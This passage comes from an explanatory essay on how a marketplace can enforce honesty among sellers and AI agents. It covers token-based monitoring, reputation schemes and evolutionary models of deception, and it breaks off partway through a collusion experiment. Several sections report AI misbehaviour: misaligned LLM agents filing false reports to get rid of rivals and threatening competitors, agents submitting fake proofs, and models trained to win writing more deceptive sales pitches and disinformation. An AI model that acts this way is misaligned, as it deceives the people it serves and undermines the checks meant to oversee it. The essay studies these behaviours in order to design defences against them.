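The payments between random members keep the number of tokens constant. If a central bank collected the fees and paid the rewards, a run of discoveries would leave everyone with so many tokens that nobody would be willing to check, and a run of clean listings would leave sellers with too few tokens to post. When violations are accidental, everyone pays the same on average, even though each charge falls on a random member instead of the offender.

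Tokens are useful only for posting. A member checks because she fears running out before she next has something to sell, and the more members compete for each checking job, the earlier she should start volunteering. Alechina and colleagues prove that if the community is large and its members are patient enough, there is a threshold for volunteering such that, when everyone follows it, nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by doing otherwise. Members then check every listing, so no violation gets through. Enforcement can be perfect because accidental violations keep happening however well members check.

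But in another equilibrium, nobody checks and everybody posts freely. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the platform announce the checking equilibrium and ask members to follow it. Once enough of them do, nobody gains by stopping.

They also simulated the system with two tokens per member, a threshold of five and a 20% rate of accidental violations. With 1,000 members, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the theoretical prediction for a million rounds. It took about five rounds per member to settle, even from a very unequal start. With 100 members, the distribution strayed about ten times further from the prediction, which may still be tolerable. The simulated members followed the threshold rule automatically, so this is evidence that the tokens keep circulating, but not that people or programs would choose to check.

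### When sellers break the rule on purpose

If sellers decide whether to break the rule, the verifier's dilemma returns, and no equilibrium has perfect enforcement. Perfect enforcement would leave no violations to find, so checkers would claim to have checked without doing so. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* makes this last point in an earlier version of the proof.

Alechina and colleagues get close to perfect enforcement by deliberately leaving some listings unchecked. Suppose an honest listing is worth $200 to a seller, a deceptive one $240, and a discarded one nothing. If the platform has one in six listings checked, a deceptive listing earns $200 on average (5/6 × 240), the same as an honest one. This meets the deterrence condition exactly, since the expected loss of $40 (1/6 × 240) equals the extra $40 a deceptive listing would bring. The platform decides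 whether to have a listing checked only after the seller submits it, so she can't hold back a deceptive listing until she knows it will go unchecked.

The seller is now indifferent between honesty and deception, and the platform uses this to control how often sellers deceive. It picks a tolerable rate of violations, say 1%, and sets the reward at 100 tokens, so a check again earns one token on average. It also tracks how many listings turn out to be deceptive. If β\* is the tolerable rate, β the observed rate and κ the value of a deceptive listing relative to an honest one (here 1.2), the platform checks with probability

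1 − β\*/(βκ).

If the observed rate rises to 2%, the chance of a check rises from 17% to 58%, and a deceptive listing earns only $100 on average. If the rate falls below 1%, the platform checks less and deception becomes profitable again. The equilibrium rate is 1%, but the designer could have set it at any other rate above zero.

This result is limited because, in the example, five out of six deceptive listings still go live, and only the number of attempts is small. The reward also has to grow as violations become rarer. At a violation rate of 0.1%, it would be 1,000 tokens, and some member would need to have that many to pay it. Alechina and colleagues suggest taking one token from each of many members instead. In simulations with a five-token reward, this was just as stable but left more members with no tokens.

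The mechanism also gives no individual seller a reason to lie exactly 1% of the time. A seller who minds lying even slightly would always be honest, so the deceptive listings would have to come from sellers who don't mind lying.

### Collusion and newcomers

Groups of sellers could agree to approve one another's deceptive listings, but this is difficult when checkers are chosen at random. If ten sellers in a community of 1,000 collude, each of their listings has a 0.9% chance of going to a partner. Alechina and colleagues show that slightly more frequent checks can compensate as long as this chance is below the tolerable rate of violations, which is 1% in the example. For a group of 50, the chance would be 4.9%, well above that rate. The platform could then require two checkers to approve each listing, because the chance that both belong to the group is about 0.2%.

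Colluders might also stage violations for each other to find. This isn't profitable, because the system picks both the checker and the member who funds the reward at random, so the group is as likely to pay the reward as to collect it.

These calculations are less reassuring if many sellers use the same AI model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave, others are likely to follow. If half of 1,000 sellers used one model and all its copies approved each other's deceptive listings, the platform would need seven checkers per listing to bring the chance that they all use that model below 1%. The Foundation recommends that monitors be different models from the ones they watch, ideally from different families.

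New members start with no tokens, so they have to earn some by checking or receive one at random before they can post. If they started with tokens, a seller could spend them, leave and rejoin under a new name without ever checking anything.

The mechanism also avoids the endless chain of guards that Hurwicz discussed. A checker who invents a violation has no proof and earns nothing, and one who ignores a real violation gives up the reward. But in the basic version everything stops when members' records disagree, so someone who wants to wreck the system could lie about the token balances. Alechina and colleagues say that standard methods from distributed computing can prevent this if fewer than a third of the members are malicious.

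### When there is no proof

Deciding whether a violation occurred often takes judgement, for example when a flattering photograph may misrepresent a scratched phone. For these cases, *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) proposes choosing a random committee of checkers and paying them by peer prediction, again in tokens.

Suppose 20% of listings are misleading. A checker who approves a listing along with the majority gets nothing. If she disagrees with the majority in either direction, she pays the seller one token. If she objects along with the majority, the seller pays her slightly less than four tokens.

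A checker who approves everything without looking loses a token whenever the majority objects. One who objects to everything also loses slightly on average, because she loses one token four times for each time she receives almost four. A careful checker who rarely makes mistakes earns about 0.8 tokens per listing.

As in other peer-prediction schemes, every checker approving everything is also an equilibrium. Alechina and colleagues expect honest checking to prevail because most members want the norm enforced. That seems plausible for Wikipedia, one of their examples, but less so for a marketplace where the checkers are competitors.

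With a suitable committee, sellers do best by submitting only listings they believe follow the rule, so the platform doesn't have to tolerate deliberate violations. The checkers still have violations to find because well-meaning sellers sometimes misjudge their own listings.

Cost limits how rare the platform can make undetected violations, because catching more of them takes larger committees of checkers. If each check costs a twentieth of a listing's value, a committee of 20 costs as much as the listing is worth. Alechina and colleagues suggest asking five checkers first, and another five only if fewer than four agree. If each checker is wrong a tenth of the time, this takes about 5.5 checkers on average instead of ten.

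### False reports against rivals

In the token and committee schemes, the system chooses who checks whom. Many platforms instead let anyone report anyone, and a seller might file a false report to get rid of a competitor. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let LLM agents (large language models that act on their own over several steps) report anyone.

The simulations used three settings. In one, agents advertised products on social media and competed for votes from simulated users. In another, pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and simulated users chose the better answer. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake whose fish stock could collapse if they took too much. Each setting had norms adapted from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards. The simulations ran for up to 15 rounds, and an agent that the platform removed earned nothing afterwards.

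Half of the agents were misaligned, meaning that they tended to pursue their goals in harmful ways. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of them by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They made others by instructing a model to win at all costs, and some versions of the instructions also encouraged it to misuse reports.

Under the simplest scheme, any report removed the accused agent. Misaligned agents broke the norms more often than the others, but they also filed false reports against rivals. In the social media and chatbot settings with the trained agents, the scheme removed honest agents nearly as fast as misaligned ones. Nobody had trained these agents to misuse reports, but some wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to eliminate a competitor. A second family of models gave similar results.

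In the fishery, the trained misaligned agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest this is because an agent that overfishes harms everyone who shares the lake, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. In the other settings, an agent gains by removing any rival, whether or not that rival has broken a rule. This suggests that false reporting was strategic. But the rate of false reports barely changed with the number of competitors, although removing one rival out of 63 should help less than removing one out of 15. Agents instructed to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishery too, and most of the population was gone within three rounds.

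### Why honest agents report

Ye and Steinhardt told every agent that it was responsible for reporting violations, but they didn't pay agents for accurate reports. In early trials of the chatbot setting, agents rarely reported even obvious violations, so Ye and Steinhardt added a reminder to consider reporting. One of their suggestions for future work is a small bonus for each confirmed report.

Some agents report violations without a reward. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study from September 2026 in which 100 AI agents worked on mathematical conjectures and some submitted fake proofs. Others audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints, although no human had told them about the fakes. But a platform can't rely on such reports without knowing how often agents stay silent.

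Fear of retaliation can also keep honest agents quiet. Ye and Steinhardt saw a few misaligned agents threaten competitors in private messages or ask other agents to report a third party. Their platform didn't reveal who had filed a report, but secrecy may not be enough. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a case where only one person can report. If the authorities act whenever she reports and never otherwise, the offender can tell from their response whether she reported, so he can threaten her in advance. Acting on her reports less predictably gives her some protection, but then some accurate reports have no effect.

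### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared the simplest scheme with four others in 12 conditions, pairing each of the three settings with each of four kinds of misaligned agent (one trained and three instructed).

The score compares the share of rule-breakers that a scheme removes with the share of rule-abiding agents that it removes. A score of 1 means the scheme does no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

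| Scheme | What a report leads to | Lowest score | Highest score | Conditions where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The platform removes the accused | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | A small AI model checks the report, and the platform removes the accused if the model confirms it | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
| Backfire | The same check, but the platform removes the reporter if the model rejects the report | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
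| RepVote | A check only if the reporters' combined reputation is high enough | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | The same as RepVote, but each false report costs more reputation than the last | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

Backfire, the severe rule, did best in five conditions, all with instructed agents. It quickly removes misaligned agents that file many false reports. But it also had the worst score in the comparison, 0.72, in the chatbot setting with trained agents. An honest agent suffers the same penalty as a habitual liar if it makes one mistaken report or if the small model wrongly rejects an accurate one.

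EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 conditions and a close third in the other. Under this scheme, a false report never gets the reporter removed and only reduces the weight of its later reports. That protects honest agents who make mistakes, but misaligned agents stay until somebody else reports them. A platform that doesn't know what kind of agents it will face has good reason to prefer EscRepVote, because the scheme's worst result was much better than those of the other schemes. EscRepVote also used less computing for checks than Checked in eight conditions.

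The rankings are less certain than they look from the scores. Each score in the main comparison is an average of eight runs. With trained agents on social media, EscRepVote scored 2.76 there but 3.40 in a separate test with four runs. Small gaps between schemes may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between Backfire's best and worst results is too large to explain that way.

### How false reports lower reputation

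The reputation schemes use a standard statistical method for estimating how reliable someone is from a record of successes and failures. It starts from a Beta distribution, which here amounts to treating each new agent as if it had already filed two accurate reports and one false one. Its initial reputation is therefore 2/3, or 0.67. If the platform has since confirmed *v* of its reports and rejected *f*, its reputation under EscRepVote is

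(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

Ye and Steinhardt set the penalty factor *k* to 3. If an agent's first report is false, its reputation falls to 2/(3 + 3), or 0.33. A second false report adds 6 to the denominator, which lowers the agent's reputation to 2/12, or 0.17.

The platform adds up the reputations of the agents who report the same target, and checks the target when the total reaches 0.67. A newcomer can trigger a check with one report. Once its reputation has fallen to 0.17, a check requires reports from four agents with that reputation, so a liar gradually loses the power to waste the platform's time or to put rivals at risk from a mistaken check.

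Escalating penalties matter because a liar can try to repair its reputation with accurate reports. The table compares three penalties for an agent that begins with false reports. The last column shows how many of 300 reports can be false if the agent instead files its accurate reports first and wants to keep at least a newcomer's reputation.

| Penalty for a false report | After one | After two | After three | False reports possible in 300 |
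|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight as an accurate report (RepVote) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 100 |
| Three times the weight | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 42 |
| Three times the weight, and growing (EscRepVote) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 9 |

With equal weights, two accurate reports make up for each false one, so an agent can lie in a third of its reports indefinitely. Tripling the penalty lowers that sustainable rate to one report in seven. With escalation, an agent needs six accurate reports to make up for one false report, 18 for two and 36 for three, so any agent that keeps filing false reports at a steady rate eventually loses its influence.

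Unfortunately, this is also true of an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes. By the same formula, an agent that is wrong once in 20 reports falls below a newcomer's reputation after about 107 reports. That hardly matters in a simulation of 15 rounds, but on a platform that runs for years, the most active honest reporters could end up with the least influence. The platform could let old mistakes expire, but that would help liars too.

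An agent with a bad reputation could also return under a new name. This can't happen in these simulations, because no agents join after the start, but on an open marketplace a seller whose reputation has fallen to 0.17 could open another account and start again at 0.67. The token mechanism deals with this by giving newcomers nothing. A reputation scheme could start them at a low value, but then honest newcomers would have trouble getting anyone to act on their reports.

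### Who decides what is true?

In these experiments, Ye and Steinhardt used GPT-5 mini to decide which agents had broken the norms, and treated its verdicts as correct when they calculated the scores. Its verdicts matched those of a more expensive AI judge for 81% to 89% of agents, but it missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the other judge found. Some of the reports counted as false may therefore have been accurate.

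In the simulations, a much smaller model checked the reports. It received the norms, the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's reason, but it could not inspect the advertised product. It could catch a claim whose wording looked deceptive, but it would probably have missed a plausible lie about a phone's battery. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to fool the checking model.

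Training or instructions made each agent either good or bad before the simulation began. The scores measure how well each scheme removes the bad agents, not whether the threat of removal makes an agent behave better. A self-interested seller who is honest when honesty is profitable fits neither group, and these experiments don't show how she would respond.

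## Can honesty last in a population with no designer?

Real sellers change their behaviour, unlike the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. A seller who sees a rival get $240 for a worn phone listed as "like new" may start using the phrase too, then go back to honest listings if buyers stop believing it. Evolutionary game theory studies populations that learn this way, where nobody plans the outcome.

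In a typical model, each agent has a strategy, such as "always describe phones honestly", and earns a payoff from its dealings with others. Sometimes an agent compares its payoff with another agent's and, if the other earned more, probably copies the other's strategy. Occasionally an agent switches to a random strategy, so a strategy can return after it has died out. The agents don't look ahead, and they needn't understand why a strategy works.

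Honesty does badly in the simplest model of a population with no designer. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2019) simulates senders who either lie or tell the truth and receivers who either believe them or don't. When lies help the sender at the receiver's expense, most senders end up lying and most receivers disbelieve them. No agent in this model can investigate or punish liars, so later work adds agents who can.

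### Knowledge as a public good

Suppose five phone dealers share a guide to spotting worn batteries. Adding an honest test result costs a dealer $1 of her time, and each result is worth $3, split equally among the five. If all of them contribute, the results are worth $15, and each dealer gets $3, for a net gain of $2. If Gina alone contributes nothing, the other four results are worth $12, and everyone gets $2.40. Gina's net gain is the full $2.40, while the others' is $1.40. Whatever the others do, she gains by contributing nothing, because the $1 she would spend brings her only $0.60. If all five reason like this, the guide stays empty and they earn nothing from it.

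This is a public goods game. *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) uses it, with the same numbers, to model knowledge sharing. In that model, defectors free-ride openly by contributing nothing, while deceivers do so secretly by contributing false information.

There are seven other strategies. Cooperators contribute to the common good and pay a small tax that supports enforcement. Loners stay out of the game for a safe payoff of 0.3. Pool-punishers pay 0.7 in every game towards a common police force, whether or not anybody offends, while peer-punishers pay 0.7 for each defector they punish. Neither kind can recognise a deceiver. Interrogators can, but they ignore defectors. Of the last two strategies, one combines interrogation with pool punishment and the other combines it with peer punishment. All the enforcers also contribute to the common good.

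Deception lowers a deceiver's payoff in two ways. First, keeping up the story takes effort, which depends on how suspicious other agents are. For each agent a deceiver has to fool, the effort equals the share of defectors in the population multiplied by one minus the deceiver's skill. With a skill of 0.5 and a fifth of the population defecting, the effort is 0.1 per agent. Second, the deceiver risks exposure. Each interrogator it meets has a 0.5 chance of exposing it, which carries a penalty of 0.8, so the expected loss is 0.4 per interrogator.

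In this model, deceivers don't make anyone more suspicious, however many there are, because they look like cooperators. In a population without open defectors, agents trust each other completely and deceiving takes no effort.

### When does cooperation survive?

Sarkadi and colleagues simulated 100 agents, all defectors at the start, for 100,000 games, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. They varied how strictly agents copy success. Strict copying means an agent always prefers the strategy that earns more, however small the difference, while weaker copying gives small differences less influence. The table counts enforcers as honest, and the agents missing from each total are loners.

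| Enforcers available | Honest, weaker copying | Honest, strict copying | Free riders, strict copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool- and peer-punishers, no deceivers in the game | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Pool- and peer-punishers | 19% | 20% | 62% |
| Pool-punishers and interrogators | 19% | 19% | 59% |
| Peer-punishers and interrogators | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Interrogators who also pool-punish | 14% | 13% | 60% |
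| Interrogators who also peer-punish | 28% | 77% | 16% |

Without deceivers, almost everybody becomes a peer-punisher. A lone defector in a group of five is punished by the other four and loses 2.8, far more than the contribution it saves. Peer-punishers lose nothing when there is nobody to punish, so they can keep the arrangement going with little loss. But a lone deceiver in the same group saves its contribution and loses nothing, because nobody there can detect it and there are no defectors to make people suspicious. Others then copy the deceiver, and cooperation collapses.

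Adding separate interrogators hardly helps. Alongside pool-punishers, under strict copying, they reduced deceivers from 29% to 21% of the population, but defectors rose from 32% to 38%. An agent that can no longer gain from pretending to contribute can defect openly instead, and interrogators don't punish open defection.

Enforcers who both interrogate and peer-punish make deception and defection net losses. In a group with four of these enforcers, a deceiver loses 1.6 on average and a defector loses 2.8, while each saves only 1.

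The same combination doesn't work with pool punishment. A pool-punisher loses 0.7 in payoff even when everyone is honest, so a cooperator who leaves the policing to others earns about 0.7 more. Cooperators therefore replace the enforcers, and free riders then exploit the cooperators. Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that shared knowledge needs decentralised regulation. They may be right, but much of the difference here comes from assuming that a central police force costs the same when there is no crime. A real platform could employ fewer inspectors as violations became rarer.

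Even the 77% result is fragile. Suppose every agent in a population is an enforcer, meaning an interrogator who also peer-punishes, and one of them becomes an ordinary cooperator. By the paper's formulas, the cooperator loses about 0.0202 per game to the tax. Each enforcer loses the same amount by questioning the cooperator, but gets back about 0.0002 as its share of the tax. The enforcers are therefore ahead by 0.0002, and under strict copying the cooperator switches back. Under weaker copying, a difference that small leaves the switch mostly to chance, and a second cooperator may appear before it happens. Each enforcer then has two agents to question, which puts the cooperators ahead by about 0.02, and they start to spread. This is probably why weaker copying reduces the honest share from 77% to 28%.

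Sarkadi and colleagues also varied the tax, the penalty and the deceivers' skill. A higher tax encouraged enforcement when the enforcers could catch deceivers, but encouraged deception when they couldn't, because honest agents were taxed for protection they didn't get. A higher penalty always reduced deception, but it raised total cooperation only where the same agents dealt with both kinds of free rider. With pool punishment, the penalty had to exceed 800, a thousand times its normal value, to help. No arrangement worked when deceivers had near-perfect skill, because both costs of deceiving fall to zero.

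### Sudden attacks and default trust

A population that copes with a few liars might not survive many arriving at once, as in a disinformation campaign. In *Self-Governing Hybrid Societies and Deception*, Sarkadi (2024) uses public goods games to study how societies of people and machines respond to large-scale deceptive attacks when their members have a limited ability to adapt.

Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026) conclude in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* that cooperation recovers robustly only if agents allow for the possibility of deception when they decide how much to trust strangers. Psychologists think that people normally assume others are telling the truth unless something makes them suspicious. This saves effort and works well while most people are honest, but during an attack, past experience is a poor guide to whether a stranger is honest.

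In *Information-theoretic models of deception*, a 2018 simulation study of "fake news", a very small group of deceivers that appeared only briefly could shift a population from cooperation towards exploitation. Whether the deceivers survived depended heavily on how much they lost by deceiving.

Constant suspicion also causes errors. Sarkadi and colleagues describe earlier work in which a very sceptical agent drew a false conclusion from a true message. They compare this to Othello, who took his wife's despair at being disbelieved as proof that she had been unfaithful.

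Reputation lets people be more selective about whom they suspect. Sarkadi and colleagues give the example of Silk Road, an illegal online drug market whose users could look up a vendor's past claims and earned rewards for exposing bad vendors. But reputation depends on what people say about each other. Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring added deceptive gossip to a model in which agents help those with a good reputation (*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, 2016). Agents no longer agreed about who was good, and cooperation collapsed.

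### Agents that model each other's beliefs

A deceiver's skill, treated so far as a fixed number, depends in practice on how well the deceiver predicts what the other side will think. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind.

Suppose a phone seller expects buyers to believe the words "like new". A buyer who anticipates this asks for a screenshot of the battery reading. A seller who anticipates the request sends a screenshot from a different phone, and a buyer who expects that trick asks for a live video. Each person here reasons one level deeper than the one before.

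Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) models deceivers and investigators who reason at different levels. It finds that investigators need to reason one level above the deceivers to dominate them. When either side succeeds at one level, the other comes under pressure to move up. The result depends on population size and on how agents learn from one another.

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) explain why the gap in levels matters in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*. An agent that reasons at a shallower level can't correctly infer the intentions of one that reasons more deeply, because the deeper agent's real plan isn't among the possibilities the shallower one can consider. They explore anomaly detection as a defence, since it requires only noticing that something doesn't fit. A buyer may never work out how a seller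 faked a video, but he can still find the price suspiciously low and walk away.

People may not be able to get very far in such a race. In *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*, Top, de Weerd and colleagues had people play a 24-move relative of rock-paper-scissors in which one player announces a move and may then play a different one. Players usually went no further than second-order reasoning, or thinking about what the other player thinks about them. They also mostly lied, although keeping to the announced moves was quicker and earned more points.

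Part of the explanation may be that people like to win. According to Song and colleagues, earlier work by Sarkadi and Lewis found that deception becomes evolutionarily stable only when agents care about doing better than others, not just about their own payoffs. A lie that costs the liar $10 and the victim $40 is pointless for someone who only wants money, but it gives someone who wants to be ahead of the victim a $30 advantage. Song and colleagues think deceivers who will accept a loss to hurt others probably can't be deterred.

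### Why better detection may not help

Cooperation can encourage deception. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) consider agents that cooperate only with those who seem cooperative. Open cheating no longer works against such agents, so cheats do better by hiding that they cheat.

*Costly hide and seek pays* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) models this contest on a grid where each agent deals with four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A cheat who exploits a cooperator earns 1.3, and the cooperator loses 0.3. Cooperators have some chance of recognising an open cheat and refusing to cooperate. Disguised cheats lose a fixed amount in every dealing to maintain the disguise, and cooperators never recognise them.

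The three strategies can form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Cooperators who recognise open cheats displace them, because cooperators still earn money from each other. Disguised cheats displace cooperators. Open cheats displace disguised ones, because cheats earn nothing from each other and only the disguised ones pay for a disguise.

This cycle explains why deception can become more common when its cost rises. A higher cost slows the spread of disguised cheats among cooperators, which leaves more cooperators to drive out the open cheats. But the open cheats were the disguised cheats' main rivals, so the disguised cheats end up better off despite the higher cost. Once the open cheats have died out, raising the cost further reduces deception. Above a cost of about 0.4, only cooperators survive, as long as they recognise at least 27% of open cheats.

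Better detection can fail for a similar reason. At a disguise cost of 0.2, as cooperators get better at spotting open cheats, disguised cheats eventually replace the open ones, and the share of cooperators barely changes. When the temptation to cheat is stronger, moderate detection can produce a population made up entirely of cooperators, but better detection destabilises it. Moderate detection lets open cheats last long enough to eliminate the disguised ones before cooperators eliminate the open cheats.

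"Detection" here means recognising cheats who make no effort to hide. Szolnoki and Perc assume that cooperators cannot see through a disguise, and say that if they could, the cost of deceit would always be a disadvantage. So the model is a warning about a platform that gets better at catching clumsy fraud, such as the use of stock photographs, but not careful fraud.

### Adding honest agents or investigators

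Song and colleagues find that adding some always-truthful AI sellers to make a platform more honest can increase lying among everyone else.

In the model, 900 agents choose between deceiving, telling the truth, and investigating, which means being honest and also checking what others say. These strategies form another rock-paper-scissors cycle. At the main settings, a deceiver gains 0.1 from meeting a truth-teller, an investigator gains 0.15 from meeting a deceiver, and a truth-teller gains 0.25 from meeting an investigator because checking lowers the investigator's payoff. Payoffs measure relative advantage, so each gain is an equal loss for the other agent.

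Song and colleagues then fixed the strategy of some agents permanently and watched how the others adapted. The table gives the strongest response they found in each kind of network. The percentages of deceivers and truth-tellers cover only the agents that were free to change strategy.

| Network | With committed truth-tellers | With committed investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with four neighbours each | 85% deceive when 13% are committed | 66% tell the truth when 29% are committed |
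| A few agents have many links | 89% deceive when 2% are committed | 74% tell the truth when 1% are committed |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 70% deceive when 30% are committed | 80% tell the truth when 20% are committed |

Committed truth-tellers ensure that deceivers always have someone to exploit. They also make investigating less attractive, because an investigator does worse than every truth-teller it meets. Committed investigators make deception unprofitable, but other agents do better by telling the truth and leaving the checking to them than by investigating too. In both cases, the strategy that spreads is the one that beats the committed agents.

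Adding more committed agents doesn't always strengthen the effect. On the grid, a smaller number shifts the cycle in one direction, while a larger number stops it and leaves the remaining agents almost static. In the network where a few agents have many links, much smaller groups of committed agents can have a strong effect. This is probably because payoffs there add up over all of an agent's links, so well-connected agents can do very well or very badly, and many neighbours see the result.

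The investigators in this model never make mistakes, so real ones would have less effect. The simulations are also only weak evidence that penalties for exposed deceivers don't end the cycle, because the formula's penalty term has the wrong sign at the settings used. A larger "penalty" therefore reduces what a deceiver loses to an investigator.

### Lies that hold a network together

Population models usually assume that a lie benefits the liar and harms the victim. *Effects of Deception in Social Networks* (Iñiguez, Govezensky et al., 2014) compares such antisocial lies with white lies, which help maintain a good relationship.

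Each agent has a private opinion and a public one, which is what others think it believes. Agents are always honest with a neighbour if they share another neighbour. With other neighbours, a white liar claims an opinion close to the neighbour's own, and an antisocial liar claims the opposite. Links between agents strengthen or weaken depending on the agents' opinions, and break when their strength reaches zero.

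When agents told as many antisocial lies as the model allowed, almost everyone in the network ended up isolated. The same amount of white lying produced small, close groups of honest agents, weakly linked by liars. Moderately deceptive agents were the most important bridges between groups, while completely dishonest ones ended up on the margins.

The rule for links explains most of this, because it gives public opinions three times the weight of private ones. For two agents with firm views, the link strengthens by 3 if they agree both privately and publicly, and by 2 if they agree only publicly. It weakens by 1 if they disagree both privately and publicly, even if both are honest. White lies create apparent agreement, so they preserve links almost by assumption. In a community where people respected honest disagreement, white lies would be much less useful.

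This model can't show whether either kind of lying would spread, because its liars never change type. In a follow-up, *Dynamics of deceptive interactions in social networks* (2015), whether an agent lies depends on its situation at the time. *A community may benefit from white lies* (2015), a summary from Aalto University, reports that harsh punishment of all lies split this network into small, tight-knit communities, and that the proportion of liars was smaller when nobody punished lying at all.

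A marketplace should therefore penalize only lies that matter to the sale. A seller who writes "lovely to deal with you" to an irritating buyer does no harm, and punishing her for it might drive people away.

### Where to intervene

The percentages in these simulations aren't estimates for a real society. Iñiguez and colleagues cite a survey in which 1,000 Americans reported an average of 1.65 lies a day, with 5% of people telling half of all the lies. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest adjusting their model to match such data, but they haven't done so, and many of their costs and penalties come from earlier models. Simulations can still show that an outcome is possible under stated assumptions, so a single simulated population in which extra truth-tellers increase lying refutes the idea that they always help.

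A platform can use the models to look for side effects before it acts. If it bans stock photographs, for instance, some of the sellers who used them will become honest, but others will take misleading photographs of their own. The platform would do better to make the same checkers responsible for both kinds of photograph, and to track the total number of deceptive listings instead of the number of stock photographs.

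Enforcement also needs funding even when violations are rare. In the most successful arrangement that Sarkadi and colleagues tested, enforcers were only 0.0002 ahead of cooperators who did no checking, and a little randomness was enough to undo it. A small retainer would give enforcers a safer margin, as long as they still had to check. A platform could test whether they were checking by planting violations.

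Raising the cost of deception is also promising, but a small increase may achieve nothing or backfire. In Szolnoki and Perc's main example, exploiting a cooperator earns 0.3 more than cooperating, and deception reliably disappears only when a disguise costs about 0.4. If a seller gains $40 from a false listing, a requirement that adds $5 to the cost of faking a battery test may just favour the more careful liars.

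The platform also influences whether sellers care about their own earnings or about beating each other. If it promotes only the ten best-rated sellers, each seller gains when a rival's rating falls. Sarkadi and Lewis found that deception is stable under this condition. Promoting every seller who meets a fixed standard would remove that reason to deceive.

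## Do AI agents obey rules that carry no penalty?

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how training language models to outcompete rivals affects their honesty. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed the models to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the article, but did not penalize them for making things up.

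For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers with different personalities each chose which one to buy. GPT-4o-mini played all the customers. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning pitch. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments on both pitches. The other two tasks worked the same way, with votes and likes in place of purchases. Afterwards, each trained model competed against its original version on new material, and GPT-4o checked the output of both for deceptive claims and other harms. El and Zou's headline results pair the gains with the harms:

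| Task | Competitive gain | Change in harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing up 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% | Disinformation up 22.3%, populist rhetoric up 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% | Disinformation up 188.6%, encouragement of harmful behaviour up 16.3% |

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so the trained sales model won 56.3% of its contests. Real people had similar tastes to the simulated customers, preferring a trained model's pitches in 56.2% of 925 choices.

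Competition can produce deception here without anyone intending it. The customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't tell an accurate claim from an invented one. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training with text feedback, the model described "soft and flexible silicone", which wasn't in the product description. If details like this win customers, the training makes them more common, whether or not they are true. In the deterrence condition, the gain from deceiving is positive and the chance of being caught is zero.

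The headline figures make winning and lying look more closely linked than they were, because some of them pair results from different models. The 6.3% gain in sales came from a Llama model whose deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from the Llama model trained with text feedback, whose sales rose by 5.9%. The election figures also combine two models. The social media figures all come from Qwen, but Llama's disinformation fell on the same task.

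The absolute rates were also low. Llama's deceptive pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. That could easily be measurement error, since GPT-4o's three checks of the original model ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%. The evidence is better for a second set of customers, whom El and Zou described by age, income and similar traits. With text feedback, Llama's rate for these customers rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and the range of the three checks before training didn't overlap with the range of the three after. Harmful text increased in 18 of the 20 main comparisons, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

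El and Zou never removed the instruction to be truthful, so their experiment can't show how much it helped. More than 96% of the sales pitches passed the check even after training. The instruction may have prevented many lies without stopping competition from adding a few more.

### Two firms and two products

*Institutional AI*, the paper that proposed governance graphs, predicts that capable agents may treat written rules as non-binding when the rules conflict with their goals. A companion paper from January 2026, also titled *Institutional AI*, tests this by comparing a written rule with a system of sanctions. The offence is collusion, in which competitors coordinate to keep prices high.

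Two firms, each run by a language model, decide in every round how much of two products to make. The price falls as their total output rises. Economists call this a Cournot market. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. The models see past prices, quantities and profits and keep notes for themselves, but they can't talk to each other. Their instructions are to maximise long-run profit.

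The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each makes only its cheaper product. In the earlier experiment by Lin and others that *Institutional AI* replicates, a product's price is $100 minus half the total output, and a unit costs a firm $40 or $50 to make. At those settings, standard theory gives these results for one round:

| What the firms do | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Compete: each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other | $63 | $1,444 each |
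| Divide the market: each makes 60 units of its cheaper product only | $70 | $1,800 each |
| One firm breaks the arrangement and also makes 20 units of its rival's product | $70 and $60 | $2,000 for that firm, $1,200 for its rival |

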